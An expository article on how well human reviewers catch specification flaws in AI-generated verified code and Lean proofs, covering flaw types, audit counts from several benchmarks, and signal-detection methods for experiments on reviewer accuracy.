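# Experiments on whether human reviewers catch flaws in AI-generated verified code and proofs

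## What a proof checker guarantees and which flaws it leaves

*Formal verification* is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a *specification*, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. A *proof checker* is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. *Verified code* is a program with an accepted proof that it meets a stated specification. Mathematicians use the same checkers for theorems, where the specification is the formal statement of the theorem.

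Writing the proofs used to be the most laborious part of verification. AI systems now write the program, specification and proof together from a description in ordinary language, a task that *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) calls vericoding. The proofs can be long. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved 300 solutions to short programming exercises correct, with a median proof length of about 160 lines. Nobody needs to read these proofs, because the proof checker checks them. But it checks them only against the specification. If the specification differs from what the user wanted, the program is wrong even though the proof is valid.

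No further proof can show that a specification matches the user's intention, because the intention is not a formal object. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, states that nobody can prove a specification correct, and that before their work the only way to find errors in one was careful manual inspection. So a person has to read the formal statement and judge whether it matches the intention. How well people do this is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which flaws the checker leaves for them to find.

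### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

A program's specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs the program must handle, and the *postcondition* describes what must be true of the output. Computer scientists write this as {P} program {Q}, which means that if P holds of the inputs, then Q holds of the outputs after the program runs.

Take a function that should sort a list of whole numbers into ascending order. It should work on any list, so the precondition is simply "true". A natural first attempt at the postcondition is that the output is in order. In Lean, a widely used proof checker and programming language, that looks like this:

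```
def Ordered (r : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ i j : Nat, i < j → j < r.length → r[i]! ≤ r[j]!
```

def mySort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem mySort_correct (xs : List Int) : Ordered (mySort xs) := by
  intro i j _ h
  simp [mySort] at h
```

The first definition makes a list ordered if, whenever position i comes before position j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The function `mySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem is that the output of `mySort` is always ordered, and the last two lines prove it. It holds because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The code is therefore verified even though it does not sort its input.

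Programs with loops need one more annotation, the *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every round. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a piece of teaching material, gives a looping program for the same postcondition. The program goes through an array of n cells and writes the number i into cell i. A suitable invariant is that after k rounds the first k cells hold the numbers 1 to k. The verifier checks that the invariant holds at the start, where k is 0 and there is nothing to show, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition at the end, when k equals n. All three checks pass because the array ends up holding the numbers 1 to n in order, but the program has overwritten the values the user wanted sorted.

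Tools differ in how much of the proving they automate. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants. The verifier then passes the resulting proof obligations to an SMT solver, a program that settles many logical and arithmetical formulas automatically. Lean is a *proof assistant*, in which a person or an AI system builds the proof step by step. This takes more work but can prove statements that a solver cannot settle. Some tools combine the two approaches, including Velvet, the verifier that Feng and colleagues use, which runs inside Lean. For a short program that decides whether a number is not prime, Velvet produced 15 obligations. Automation settled 14, and the last, a fact about divisors and square roots, needed an interactive proof.

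### What "accepted" means

In Lean's editor, two blue ticks appear next to a theorem that Lean has accepted. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, the ticks mean that Lean has interpreted the statement using the definitions in the current file and its imports, and that the kernel (the core program that checks proofs) has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in those files. The sorting example will show why the definitions matter.

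The same guidance describes stronger checks for people who have reason to distrust a proof. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category, alongside code whose author is trying to mislead. A user can list the axioms a theorem depends on, or use a separate tool, lean4checker, to replay the stored proofs through the kernel. When the stakes are high, the user can write the theorem statement in a trusted file and run comparator, which builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. Each check rules out some way of cheating, but the result can still be wrong if Lean's logic is unsound, if one of a few pieces of software has a bug, or if a human made an error in the trusted statement.

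### Five ways to get sorting wrong

**The postcondition is too weak.** `mySort` is a simple example. The obvious repair is to require that the output contain the right elements, but it is easy to state that requirement incompletely. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post by Sergey and Yueyang Feng (2026), gives a specification that a language model might produce, which requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain every element of the input. This accepts [1, 2, 3, 10] as a sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. The Lean formula in the post has a second gap that its English paraphrase does not mention. Its index into the input starts above 0, so it does not constrain the first element and also accepts [1, 2].

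A working postcondition for a sorting function requires the output to be ordered and to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each appearing the same number of times. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) gives a specification of this form, plus a limit on the number of operations, for an insertion sort that AI agents wrote and verified.

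**Nothing satisfies the precondition.** Suppose the function only has to handle non-empty lists without repeats. The author writes that the length is at least 1 and that, for all positions i and j, the number at i differs from the number at j, but forgets to add that i and j must be different positions. When they are the same, the precondition requires a number to differ from itself, so no list satisfies it. {P} program {Q} then holds for every program, including `mySort`, and the checker accepts the proof.

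A postcondition can be too strong. For example, if the definition of `Ordered` uses < instead of ≤ and the permutation clause stays, the list [2, 2] has no acceptable output. Trying to prove a program correct tends to expose this kind of error, because no program can meet the specification. The error can go unnoticed, though, if someone narrows the precondition to lists without repeats. The proof is then valid, but it covers fewer inputs than the user asked for. The error can also go unnoticed when the postcondition rules out some correct outputs but leaves at least one. Feng and colleagues found two such specifications among those their own system generated, with constraints that the task had not mentioned, such as a rule for breaking ties.

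**A definition doesn't match its name.** Suppose the theorem correctly states that the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input, but "permutation" is defined elsewhere in the file to mean only that the two lists contain the same numbers. That definition ignores how often each number occurs, so a program that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] verifies. A reviewer who reads only the theorem will not see the flaw.

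The misleading definition may also come from the language. Sergey describes a benchmark task whose program must return the last position of a given number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent. The human-written postcondition checks that the number is in the array at the returned position. In Lean, looking past the end of an array of integers this way returns 0 by default, so if the array is empty and the user is searching for 0, the postcondition accepts position 0 as correct. It also accepts −2, because nobody had limited the result to valid positions. In another benchmark task, on binary numbers, the postcondition treats the character "/" as the digit 0 because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0 instead of going negative. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have proved something, covers the extreme case, in which a user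 names a complicated statement TheRiemannHypothesis and proves it, although it is not the Riemann hypothesis.

**The proof rests on an assumed axiom.** An axiom is a statement taken as true without proof, and Lean lets users add their own. If the file contains the axiom that `mySort` returns an ordered permutation of its input, the full correctness theorem follows in one step, even though `mySort` still returns the empty list. The axiom is false, and a false assumption can be used to prove any statement. According to Lean's documentation, the system cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. This flaw is the easiest of these to catch mechanically, because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. Any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones needs an explanation. The list also exposes `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

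### What a reviewer still has to read

A reviewer can skip the proof and the loop invariants, since a false or weak invariant makes the proof fail rather than letting a wrong result pass. The reviewer still has to read the statement being proved, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any added axioms. In a project with thousands of declarations, even finding these is tedious.

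*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that lists what a reviewer should check to confirm that a theorem means what it should. Starting from a theorem the reviewer chooses, the tool lists the project's definitions and theorems that the theorem's statement mentions, leaving out those that only its proof mentions. It then does the same for each item it has listed, except that for a definition it includes everything mentioned, because the body of a definition fixes its meaning. Finally, it adds all the project's axioms. If everything on the list means what it should, and Lean's standard library and its mathematics library Mathlib are also right, then the theorem means what it should.

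They ran the tool on selected theorems from six Lean projects.

| Project | Theorems | Declarations behind each theorem | Left to read | Average reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime number theorem | 8 | 213–315 | 1–2 | 99% |
| Carleson's theorem (Fourier series) | 9 | 885–1,963 | 5–105 | 96% |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 46–227 | 2–14 | 94% |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 5 | 29–337 | 11–94 | 69% |
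| Fermat's Last Theorem (milestones) | 6 | 4–31 | 1–16 | 60% |
| XMSS encoding (cryptography) | 5 | 9–45 | 8–22 | 27% |

The percentage reduction is a poor predictor of how much a reviewer still has to read. The cryptography project has the lowest reduction but leaves at most 22 declarations per theorem, while two of the Carleson theorems have reductions of about 90% and still leave 105. Yanahama and Sannai point out that the reduction depends on the mix of theorems and definitions behind a result, because supporting theorems drop off the reviewer's list and definitions stay. This makes the reduction less helpful for verified code than for mathematics. A correctness theorem mentions the program, which is a definition, so the program and everything it calls stay on the list, even though a reviewer with a complete postcondition has little reason to read them.

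Yanahama and Sannai counted declarations, which vary in length and difficulty, and left measuring reading time to future experiments with mathematicians. A reader given a shorter list of declarations may still miss a bad definition of "permutation" in it.

Another way to reduce what reviewers must read is to settle the statement before anyone proves it. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository of research problems in Lean that serves this purpose. When OpenAI announced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the formal version used the repository's existing statement, with changes only to imports, attributes, namespace and notation. Reviewers with no stake in the proof had already examined that statement. A program commissioned for a new purpose seldom has an existing statement to use.

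### How often the statement is wrong

Several groups have counted flaws in existing collections, and it matters who wrote the statements in each. Wang and colleagues had language models write specifications and programs for exercises from the website LeetCode. One of them, who has experience with Lean, checked 300 of the files by hand, without help from any model. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 published papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed each one in depth before asking AI models to look for mistakes. In the *Formal Conjectures* repository, contributors wrote the early statements by hand and now mostly use AI tools, and people review every contribution. Sergey tested the human-written reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks for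 verified programming in Lean. Swamy and Lahiri looked at 52 textbook algorithms for which AI agents had written the specification, program and proof.

| Collection | Author of the statements | How the flaws came to light | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeetCode exercises (Wang and colleagues) | Language models | Human review, plus one proof attempt | 22 of 300 problems |
| Annals theorems (Browning and colleagues) | People | AI audit after human review | 11 of 50 |
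| *Formal Conjectures*, all fixes (Browning and colleagues) | People, later mostly with AI tools | Reviewers, users and AI provers | 511 merged fixes; 3,604 statements |
| *Formal Conjectures*, audited sample (Firsching and colleagues) | As above | Earlier fixes plus manual and AI-assisted checks | 14 of 100 |
| VERINA and CLEVER (Sergey) | People | Automated testing | 13 of 188 and 18 of 104 |
| Textbook algorithms (Swamy and Lahiri) | AI agents | Small test proofs, written by agents | 8 of 52 |

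These figures do not all measure the same thing. The 22 problems in the LeetCode set contain 23 faulty components. Ten are in the program, and an attempt to prove the program correct would expose them. The other 13 are in a precondition or a postcondition, where a proof checker can miss them. For someone reading verified code, a rate of 4 or 5% is therefore more accurate than the headline 7%.

One statement can need several fixes, so the 511 fixes don't give an error rate. Firsching and colleagues, counting differently, report 291 fixed cases among 7,559 statements, a total that includes sanity checks and other supporting material. Their audited sample is more useful, and they also report how much each flaw mattered. Of the 14 unfaithful statements, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as difficult as the intended problems, four were impossible to prove as written,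 and three were weaker than the intended claim. Only the last three could lead to a prover being credited with a result it had not proved.

Sergey's figure of about 10% comes from property-based testing, which searches for counterexamples by trying many random values. For each benchmark task, he and Feng took an input with its intended output and checked that the precondition admits the input, that the postcondition accepts the intended output, and that it rejects every other output. The weak sorting specification that allows extra elements fails the last check almost at once, because when the input is the empty list, the postcondition accepts [0] as well as the correct output, the empty list. The 10% figure combines rates of about 7% for VERINA and 17% for CLEVER. The breakdown that Feng and colleagues had published a month earlier attributes one of CLEVER's 18 cases to a bug in the reference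 program and marks another as only possibly incorrect.

The algorithms that Swamy and Lahiri examined come closest to what a user of an AI coding system would receive. One was a hash table, a structure for storing and looking up data. Its insert operation returns "false" when the table is full, but the specification also allowed "false" in other cases, so a program that refused every insertion would have met it. The postcondition for Prim's algorithm, which should find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, covered little more than the shapes of the arrays and some boundary values. After repairs, the agents could prove that small examples gave the expected results. Swamy and Lahiri reviewed the tests for the other 44 algorithms and still thought it hasty to call those specifications precise, since small tests can miss gaps.

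Human-written specifications also contain errors, so the table does not show that models write worse specifications than people. On 188 VERINA tasks, Feng and colleagues judged 5 of their system's specifications to be wrong or too strict and found problems in 16 of the human-written references. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because its output had already been tested and repaired and the researchers settled the disagreements themselves. Still, the people had published their specifications as reference answers.

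Sometimes the published theorem is itself wrong. For seven of the 50 Annals papers, the AI audit found that the theorem is false as stated because it omits an assumption, usually a trivial one. A reviewer who compares the Lean statement with the paper word for word would approve a faithful copy of a false theorem. Anyone who builds test material from such collections therefore has to decide whether "flawed" means differing from the published text or from what its author meant.

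Human reviewers missed flaws in both collections where people had read every statement. In the Annals set, mathematicians with Lean experience missed 11 despite careful work. In the LeetCode set, the reviewer missed two specification errors that were found only when proof attempts failed. One error was in a clause of the form "for all i, i < n → A ↔ B". Lean groups this as "(i < n → A) ↔ B", although it reads naturally as "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does". When i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the clause requires B there too. As a result, the postcondition rejected every output.

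Proof attempts also miss some flaws. Each LeetCode file contains a readable postcondition and an executable one, with a theorem stating that the two agree. For nine problems, a prover had established that theorem before the reviewer noticed that both postconditions contained the same misreading of the exercise.

Each of these counts is a lower bound because it includes only the flaws that one method found. The counts show that flawed statements are common enough to be worth looking for, and they provide real examples, but they don't measure how good the reviewers were. Readers of the Annals statements missed eleven flaws. Calculating their detection rate, the share of flawed items that a reviewer judges flawed, also requires the number they caught. Researchers also have to account for response bias, a reviewer's general tendency to accept or to reject. To measure both, they have to know in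 advance which items are flawed and control who sees them and under what conditions.

### The vocabulary of experiments

In a *controlled experiment*, researchers change one condition, keep everything else as equal as they can, and compare the results. They usually assign participants to conditions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. To test whether reviewers miss more flaws when they see a notice that a proof checker has accepted the item, researchers could show reviewers flawed and correct sorting specifications, some with the notice and some without, and count the mistakes under each condition.

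A *confound* is a difference between the conditions, other than the one being tested, that could produce the same result. If the specifications with the notice are also longer, reviewers might miss more flaws because of the length. If reviewers choose whether to see the notice, cautious reviewers may choose differently from the rest, and the groups would then differ in caution as well as in whether they saw the notice.

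In a *between-subjects* design, each participant works under only one condition, so what they learn under one condition can't affect their work under the other. But reviewers differ a great deal in skill, and in small groups those differences can hide the effect of the notice. Researchers then need many participants, which is difficult when participants must be able to read Lean.

A *within-subjects* design puts every participant through all the conditions and compares each person's results across them. This largely cancels out differences in skill, so the experiment needs fewer participants. But the order of the conditions can affect the results. A reviewer who notices that a sorting specification lacks its permutation clause will look for that clause in every later one, which improves their performance in whichever condition comes second.

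A *crossover design* controls for practice by varying the order. Half the participants work first with the notice and then without it, and the other half do the reverse, on fresh items each time. If practice helps both halves equally, it cancels out of the comparison. But reviewers who start with the notice may get into the habit of skimming and continue after it is removed, while those who start without it read closely throughout. Averaging over the two orders would then understate the effect of the notice. The researchers would have to use only the first half of each session, which amounts to a between-subjects experiment with half the data.

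## How to measure whether a reviewer catches a flaw

Every experimental design needs a rule for deciding whether a reviewer caught the flaw in an item. A good rule requires the reviewer to judge the item flawed without any hint about it, and then to show what is wrong by pointing to the faulty part or giving a case that exposes it.

A reviewer can reject a flawed item without having caught the flaw, so verdicts alone are not enough. For example, someone who rejects every item has a detection rate of 100%. To notice this, researchers have to include sound items and report how often reviewers reject them (the false-alarm rate) next to the detection rate.

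A reviewer can also reject an item for the wrong reason. For example, a reviewer might reject the sorting specification because they think "ascending" rules out repeated numbers, when its actual flaw is that it allows extra elements in the output. The verdict is right, but an author who acts on the complaint will change ≤ to <, which adds a second flaw and leaves the first in place.

A reviewer who feels uneasy about a flawed item but doesn't act on the suspicion hasn't caught the flaw, because the item still goes through. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research that linked particular patterns of brain activity to the moment when a reviewer suspects or detects a bug, but such a pattern might show only that something bothered the reviewer. In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, Honfi (2017) had 54 graduate students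 judge whether automatically generated tests matched what the code was supposed to do, and let them skip any test they were unsure about. Nobody skipped one, although the students said afterwards that they were not very confident in their answers.

Asking reviewers to repair the item would measure something other than whether they caught the flaw. A reviewer who sees that `mySort` returns the empty list may replace it with a program that sorts, but the specification would still accept the empty list. Another reviewer may see that the specification lacks a permutation clause but not know how to write one in Lean. A repair task could count the first reviewer as a success and the second as a failure, though only the second caught the specification flaw.

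### Asking for the flaw itself

Asking reviewers to point to the flaw works when the specification contains something wrong, such as < in place of ≤. It works badly for omissions. If a sorting specification fails to require that the output be a permutation of the input, there is no faulty line to point to. Reviewers can also find the flaw by luck, since a random guess among five clauses has a one in five chance of hitting the faulty one.

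Asking reviewers for a case that exposes the flaw avoids both problems. If a postcondition is too weak, the case is an input with a wrong output that the postcondition accepts, such as the empty list as input and [0] as output. If it is too strong, the case is an input with a correct output that it rejects. For a precondition, the case is an input that it wrongly admits or excludes. If researchers have a correct, executable reference specification, software can check whether the reviewed specification and the reference disagree about the case. Some flaws in mathematical statements have no such simple case, so reviewers have to explain them in words, and someone who doesn't know the reviewers' experimental condition has to grade the explanations.

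If reviewers have to supply a case only when they reject, accepting is quicker. Researchers can reduce this difference by also asking for something when reviewers accept, such as a wrong output that the specification correctly rejects.

Many people look for exposing cases anyway. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 programmers judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition, in this case a postcondition. Ten other programmers thought aloud while doing the same task. In 18 of the 29 cases where one of these ten thought an assertion was wrong, the programmer worked through an example on which it would fail, usually to confirm an existing suspicion.

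In the main experiment, programmers gave a verdict and some ratings but were not asked to identify the flaw. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, and we can't tell how many of the 49% were rejected for the right reason. Suppose people who miss the flaw in an incorrect assertion still reject it 26% of the time, for some mistaken reason. The share who saw the flaw is then (0.49 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 31%. The assumption is crude, but the gap between 49% and 31% is big enough to justify asking reviewers what the flaw is.

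### How experimenters know the right answer

Researchers can usually be certain that an item is flawed, because a single case that exposes the flaw is enough to prove it. Showing that an item is sound is much harder, because no proof can show that a specification matches the intention behind it. One approach is to write a reference specification, examine it closely, and use a proof checker to confirm that each item meant to be sound is logically equivalent to it. The reference itself could still be wrong.

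Property-based testing takes less work. A counterexample proves that the item is flawed, but passing every test only makes soundness more likely. Independent experts can compare the item with its description in ordinary language and may also notice that the description is unclear. But mathematicians missed flaws in 11 of the 50 Annals theorems, so expert agreement alone is weak evidence that an item is sound.

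Mistakes in the answer key lower good reviewers' scores most. A reviewer who rejects 80% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones has a true false-alarm rate of 10%. If one in ten of the supposedly sound items has a flaw that the researchers overlooked, the measured rate rises to 17%, because the researchers count correct rejections of those items as false alarms. Sergey found flaws in about one in ten human-written reference specifications. Researchers can look for such items by reading the reasons people give for rejecting "sound" ones, and then correct the key for every reviewer.

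Vague descriptions cause a similar problem. Honfi planted faults in two open-source libraries, so it was known which tests captured faulty behaviour. But one correct test involved the factorial of 171, which is too large for the number format. The documentation warned that such values would overflow but didn't explain how. The code returned infinity, and an unusually large number of students marked the test as wrong, probably because they expected an error message. Kaufman and Murali removed three functions because of ambiguities like this, after three members of the team independently reviewed the material.

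The definition of "flawed" needs the same care. Kaufman and Murali counted an assertion as correct if it never rejects a right output, even if it also accepts wrong ones. One of their functions, `common`, should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The "correct" assertion requires only that every returned element be in both lists and that the output be sorted and free of repeats, so an empty output always passes, as it did for `mySort`. A partial check like this is useful in ordinary testing, but it would be badly flawed as the whole specification of verified code. The programmers rated completeness separately. The 49% therefore measures how often they spot assertions that reject right outputs, and is weak evidence of how often they spot gaps.

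### Separating skill from a tendency to accept

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each depend on how well the reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones and on how readily the reviewer rejects items. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether people can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection.

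The theory assumes that each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds some threshold. Suspicion varies among both sound and flawed items, but a reviewer with any skill finds the flawed ones more suspicious on average. In the standard version, the suspicion levels for each kind of item follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and both distributions have the same spread. If we measure suspicion in standard deviations and set the average for sound items at 0, the average for flawed items is d′, the reviewer's sensitivity.

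To get d′ from the two rates, we need the function z. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on the bell curve with p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Call the detection rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the threshold t. F is the share of the sound curve above t, so z(F) = −t. H is the share of the flawed curve above t, and since that curve has its centre at d′, z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other gives

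d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A neutral reviewer's threshold is halfway between the two averages, at d′/2. The response bias c is the distance from there to the reviewer's actual threshold, t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed items from sound ones. The reviewer tends to accept items if c is positive and to reject them if it is negative. Some researchers leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses what positive and negative values mean.

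For the assertions, H is 0.49 and F is 0.26, so z(H) is about −0.025 and z(F) about −0.643. This gives

d′ = −0.025 + 0.643 ≈ 0.62

c = −½(−0.025 − 0.643) ≈ 0.33

The programmers were poor at telling flawed assertions from sound ones, and they tended to accept them. Under the model, someone with a d′ of 0.62 who sees a flawed and a sound item side by side picks out the flawed one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing this bias would not help much, because a neutral reviewer with the same d′ would reject 62% of flawed items and 38% of sound ones. To catch 95% of the flaws, the reviewer would also have to reject about 85% of the sound items.

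The right remedy depends on whether sensitivity or bias has changed. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty products as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in bias, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined. Suppose a warning about AI errors raised the programmers' detection rate from 49% to 70% and their false-alarm rate from 26% to 46%. Their d′ would still be about 0.62, so they would be more willing to report flaws but no better at telling flawed work from sound work.

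### Why accuracy misleads when flaws are rare

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. When half the items are flawed, the programmers' rates give an accuracy of about 61%, compared with 50% for someone who accepts everything. In real work, flaws may be much rarer. Suppose a reviewer with the same two rates checks 2,000 items, 5% of which are flawed.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
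| Flawed items | 49 | 51 | 100 |
| Sound items | 494 | 1,406 | 1,900 |
| All items | 543 | 1,457 | 2,000 |

The review reduced the share of flawed items only from 5% to 3.5% (51 of the 1,457 accepted items), and it rejected 26% of the sound ones. About nine in ten rejections are false alarms.

The reviewer is about 73% accurate, while someone who accepts everything unread is 95% accurate. Even a much better reviewer, who catches 75% of the flaws and rejects only 9% of the sound items, is 90% accurate. When flaws are this rare, accuracy depends mostly on how few items the reviewer rejects.

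Accuracy also weights both kinds of mistake equally. Rejecting a sound item may waste an hour of somebody's time, while accepting a flawed one may put a bug into a medical device. With 19 sound items for every flawed one, a neutral threshold minimizes expected harm only if missing a flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is worse than that, the reviewer should lean towards rejecting.

The calculation assumes that H and F stay the same when flaws become rare, which may not be true. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, changing the proportion of fakes shifted people's bias but had no detectable effect on d′.

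### Confidence and calibration

If reviewers are less confident when they are wrong, a team can send their least confident verdicts to a second person. Researchers often check whether confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for other levels. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of 50 verdicts and only 30 (60%) are right, the reviewer is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

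Confidence ratings help identify which items to check again only if reviewers are more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Someone who is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings are the same for right and wrong verdicts.

Kaufman and Murali found no such difference. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the verdict was right or wrong and whether the assertion was correct or incorrect. These ratings cannot show how well calibrated the programmers were, because nobody knows what percentage a 4 stands for. Researchers who want to measure calibration should ask for percentages and tell every participant what share of the items is flawed. Otherwise, people who expect flaws to be rare will look badly calibrated in an experiment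 where half the items are flawed.

### Where the formulas break down

The formula for d′ requires flawed and sound items to have the same spread of suspicion. Flawed specifications may well vary more than sound ones, because some flaws are glaring and others almost invisible. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. The spread was 40 to 50% larger when the target was present, and d′ was on average 29 to 36% higher than a measure that allows for unequal spreads.

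The size of the error depends on bias, so d′ no longer cleanly separates ability from bias. In one simulated example, the true sensitivity is 1.18, but the formula gives 1.33 if the observer reports a target only on strong evidence and 0.67 if the observer reports one readily. Similarly, if telling reviewers that a proof checker accepted an item makes them reject less often, their d′ could rise even though they are no better at finding flaws.

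Researchers can check the spreads by replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a scale, say from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed). They calculate H and F counting only the 6s as rejections, then counting the 5s and 6s, and so on, which gives five pairs of rates. If suspicion follows normal distributions, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line. Its slope is the spread for sound items divided by the spread for flawed ones, so a slope of 1 supports the simple formula. Plotting H against F gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. The area under it is the chance that a reviewer shown a flawed item and a sound one side by side would pick out the flawed one, and it measures sensitivity even when the spreads differ.

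These formulas only work if the options run in order from sound to flawed. "Too weak", "too strong" and "fine" do not, so researchers would have to combine the first two before using the formulas.

Miyoshi and colleagues got similar results from response times, treating faster answers as more confident. This method may not carry over to specifications. Kaufman and Murali's programmers took longest, 123 seconds on average, when they correctly rejected an assertion, perhaps because finding a counterexample takes time.

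Another difficulty is that reviewers can judge only a few items each. If someone catches every flaw, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared two common fixes by simulation. The better one adds 0.5 to each person's four counts (flawed items rejected, flawed items accepted, and the same for sound items), even when no score is extreme. With five flawed and five sound items, a perfect reviewer then has an H of 5.5/6, an F of 0.5/6, and a d′ of about 2.8. Missing one flaw lowers d′ to about 2.1, a drop larger than the programmers' entire d′ of 0.62.

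Pooling everyone's answers, as in the calculation for the assertions, avoids infinite values but distorts d′. Suppose one reviewer rejects 50% of flawed items and 2% of sound ones, while another rejects 98% and 50%. Each has a d′ of about 2, but their average rates, 74% and 26%, give a d′ of only 1.3. Recruiting more reviewers of the same two kinds would not remove the distortion.

Pooling over items has the same effect. When each item appears in two versions, researchers can calculate d′ and c separately for each item, as *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* shows for experiments in linguistics. Kaufman and Murali give the rates for five of their functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, so readers can calculate d′ and c for those functions.

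| Function | What it should do | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `common` | List the elements two lists share | 10% | 8% | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| `match_parens` | Check whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 82% | 82% | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| `has_close_elements` | Check whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 18% | 23% | −0.20 | 0.83 |
| `any_int` | Check whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the others | 75% | 18% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
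| `choose_num` | Find the largest even number in a range | 60% | 39% | 0.54 | 0.01 |

These functions had the largest and smallest gaps between people's success on the correct and the incorrect version. Each rate is based on only a dozen or so answers, so the individual values are unreliable, but the differences between functions are large. Most programmers accepted both assertions for `common` and rejected both for `match_parens`, and they could hardly tell the correct assertion from the incorrect one for either function. They did much better on `any_int`. The pooled d′ of 0.62 does not show these differences. Pooling probably makes it too low as a measure of typical sensitivity, while unequal spreads may make it too high.

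*Multilevel regression* deals with the pooling problem by estimating typical sensitivity and bias together with how much people and items vary. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a tutorial on the method. The model gives the probability that a reviewer rejects an item as Φ(d′x − c), where x is ½ for flawed items and −½ for sound ones, and Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. Researchers let d′ and c vary from person to person and from item to item. Extreme scores cause less trouble because each person's estimate also draws on everyone else's answers.

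Ignoring the differences between items can make results look more certain than they are. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* is a meta-analysis of experiments in which people judged whether arguments were valid, a task close to checking a proof. Leaving the differences between items out of the model hardly changed most estimates, but it markedly reduced the estimated uncertainty about the ratio of the spreads for valid and invalid arguments. The differences between those items were modest. If specifications differ as much as the five functions in the table, researchers will need to test many specifications, with many reviewers, before they can generalise to specifications they did not test.

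## What experiments on formal methods tools have measured

Experiments in which people use verification tools seldom report a detection rate, let alone d′. Many count how often participants got the verifier to accept their work.

In *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), ter Beek and Ferrari give guidelines for studies that test *formal methods*, the mathematically based techniques and tools for building dependable software, and say such studies are rare. An experimenter starts with a *construct*, an abstract quality such as effectiveness, and chooses a countable measure of it. *Construct validity* is how well the measure captures the quality. Their example for a bug-finding tool is the number of bugs found divided by the number known to be in the test material. For a reviewer, this ratio is the detection rate, which needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate.

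Verifier acceptance is an attractive measure because it is quick and applies the same standard to all participants. But it has poor construct validity as a measure of whether someone caught a specification flaw, since the verifier would accept `mySort`. Any measure has this weakness if a participant who leaves a specification flaw in place would score no lower for it.

### Counting what the verifier accepts

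In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002), Nimmer and Ernst compared two tools that help programmers write specifications. The 41 participants were experienced programmers but new to ESC/Java, which checks Java programs for run-time errors such as reading past the end of an array. ESC/Java needs annotations, including preconditions, postconditions and conditions that every object of a class must meet. Each participant annotated two of three small textbook programs, with up to an hour per program, and could not change the code.

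Some participants had no help. Others had Houdini, which adds annotations that the user does not see and discards those that ESC/Java cannot verify. The rest received programs already annotated by Daikon, a tool that runs a program on test inputs and proposes properties that held every time. A participant succeeded if ESC/Java gave no warnings. Nobody succeeded on one program, a queue. On the other two, 36% succeeded without Houdini or Daikon and 71% with one of them.

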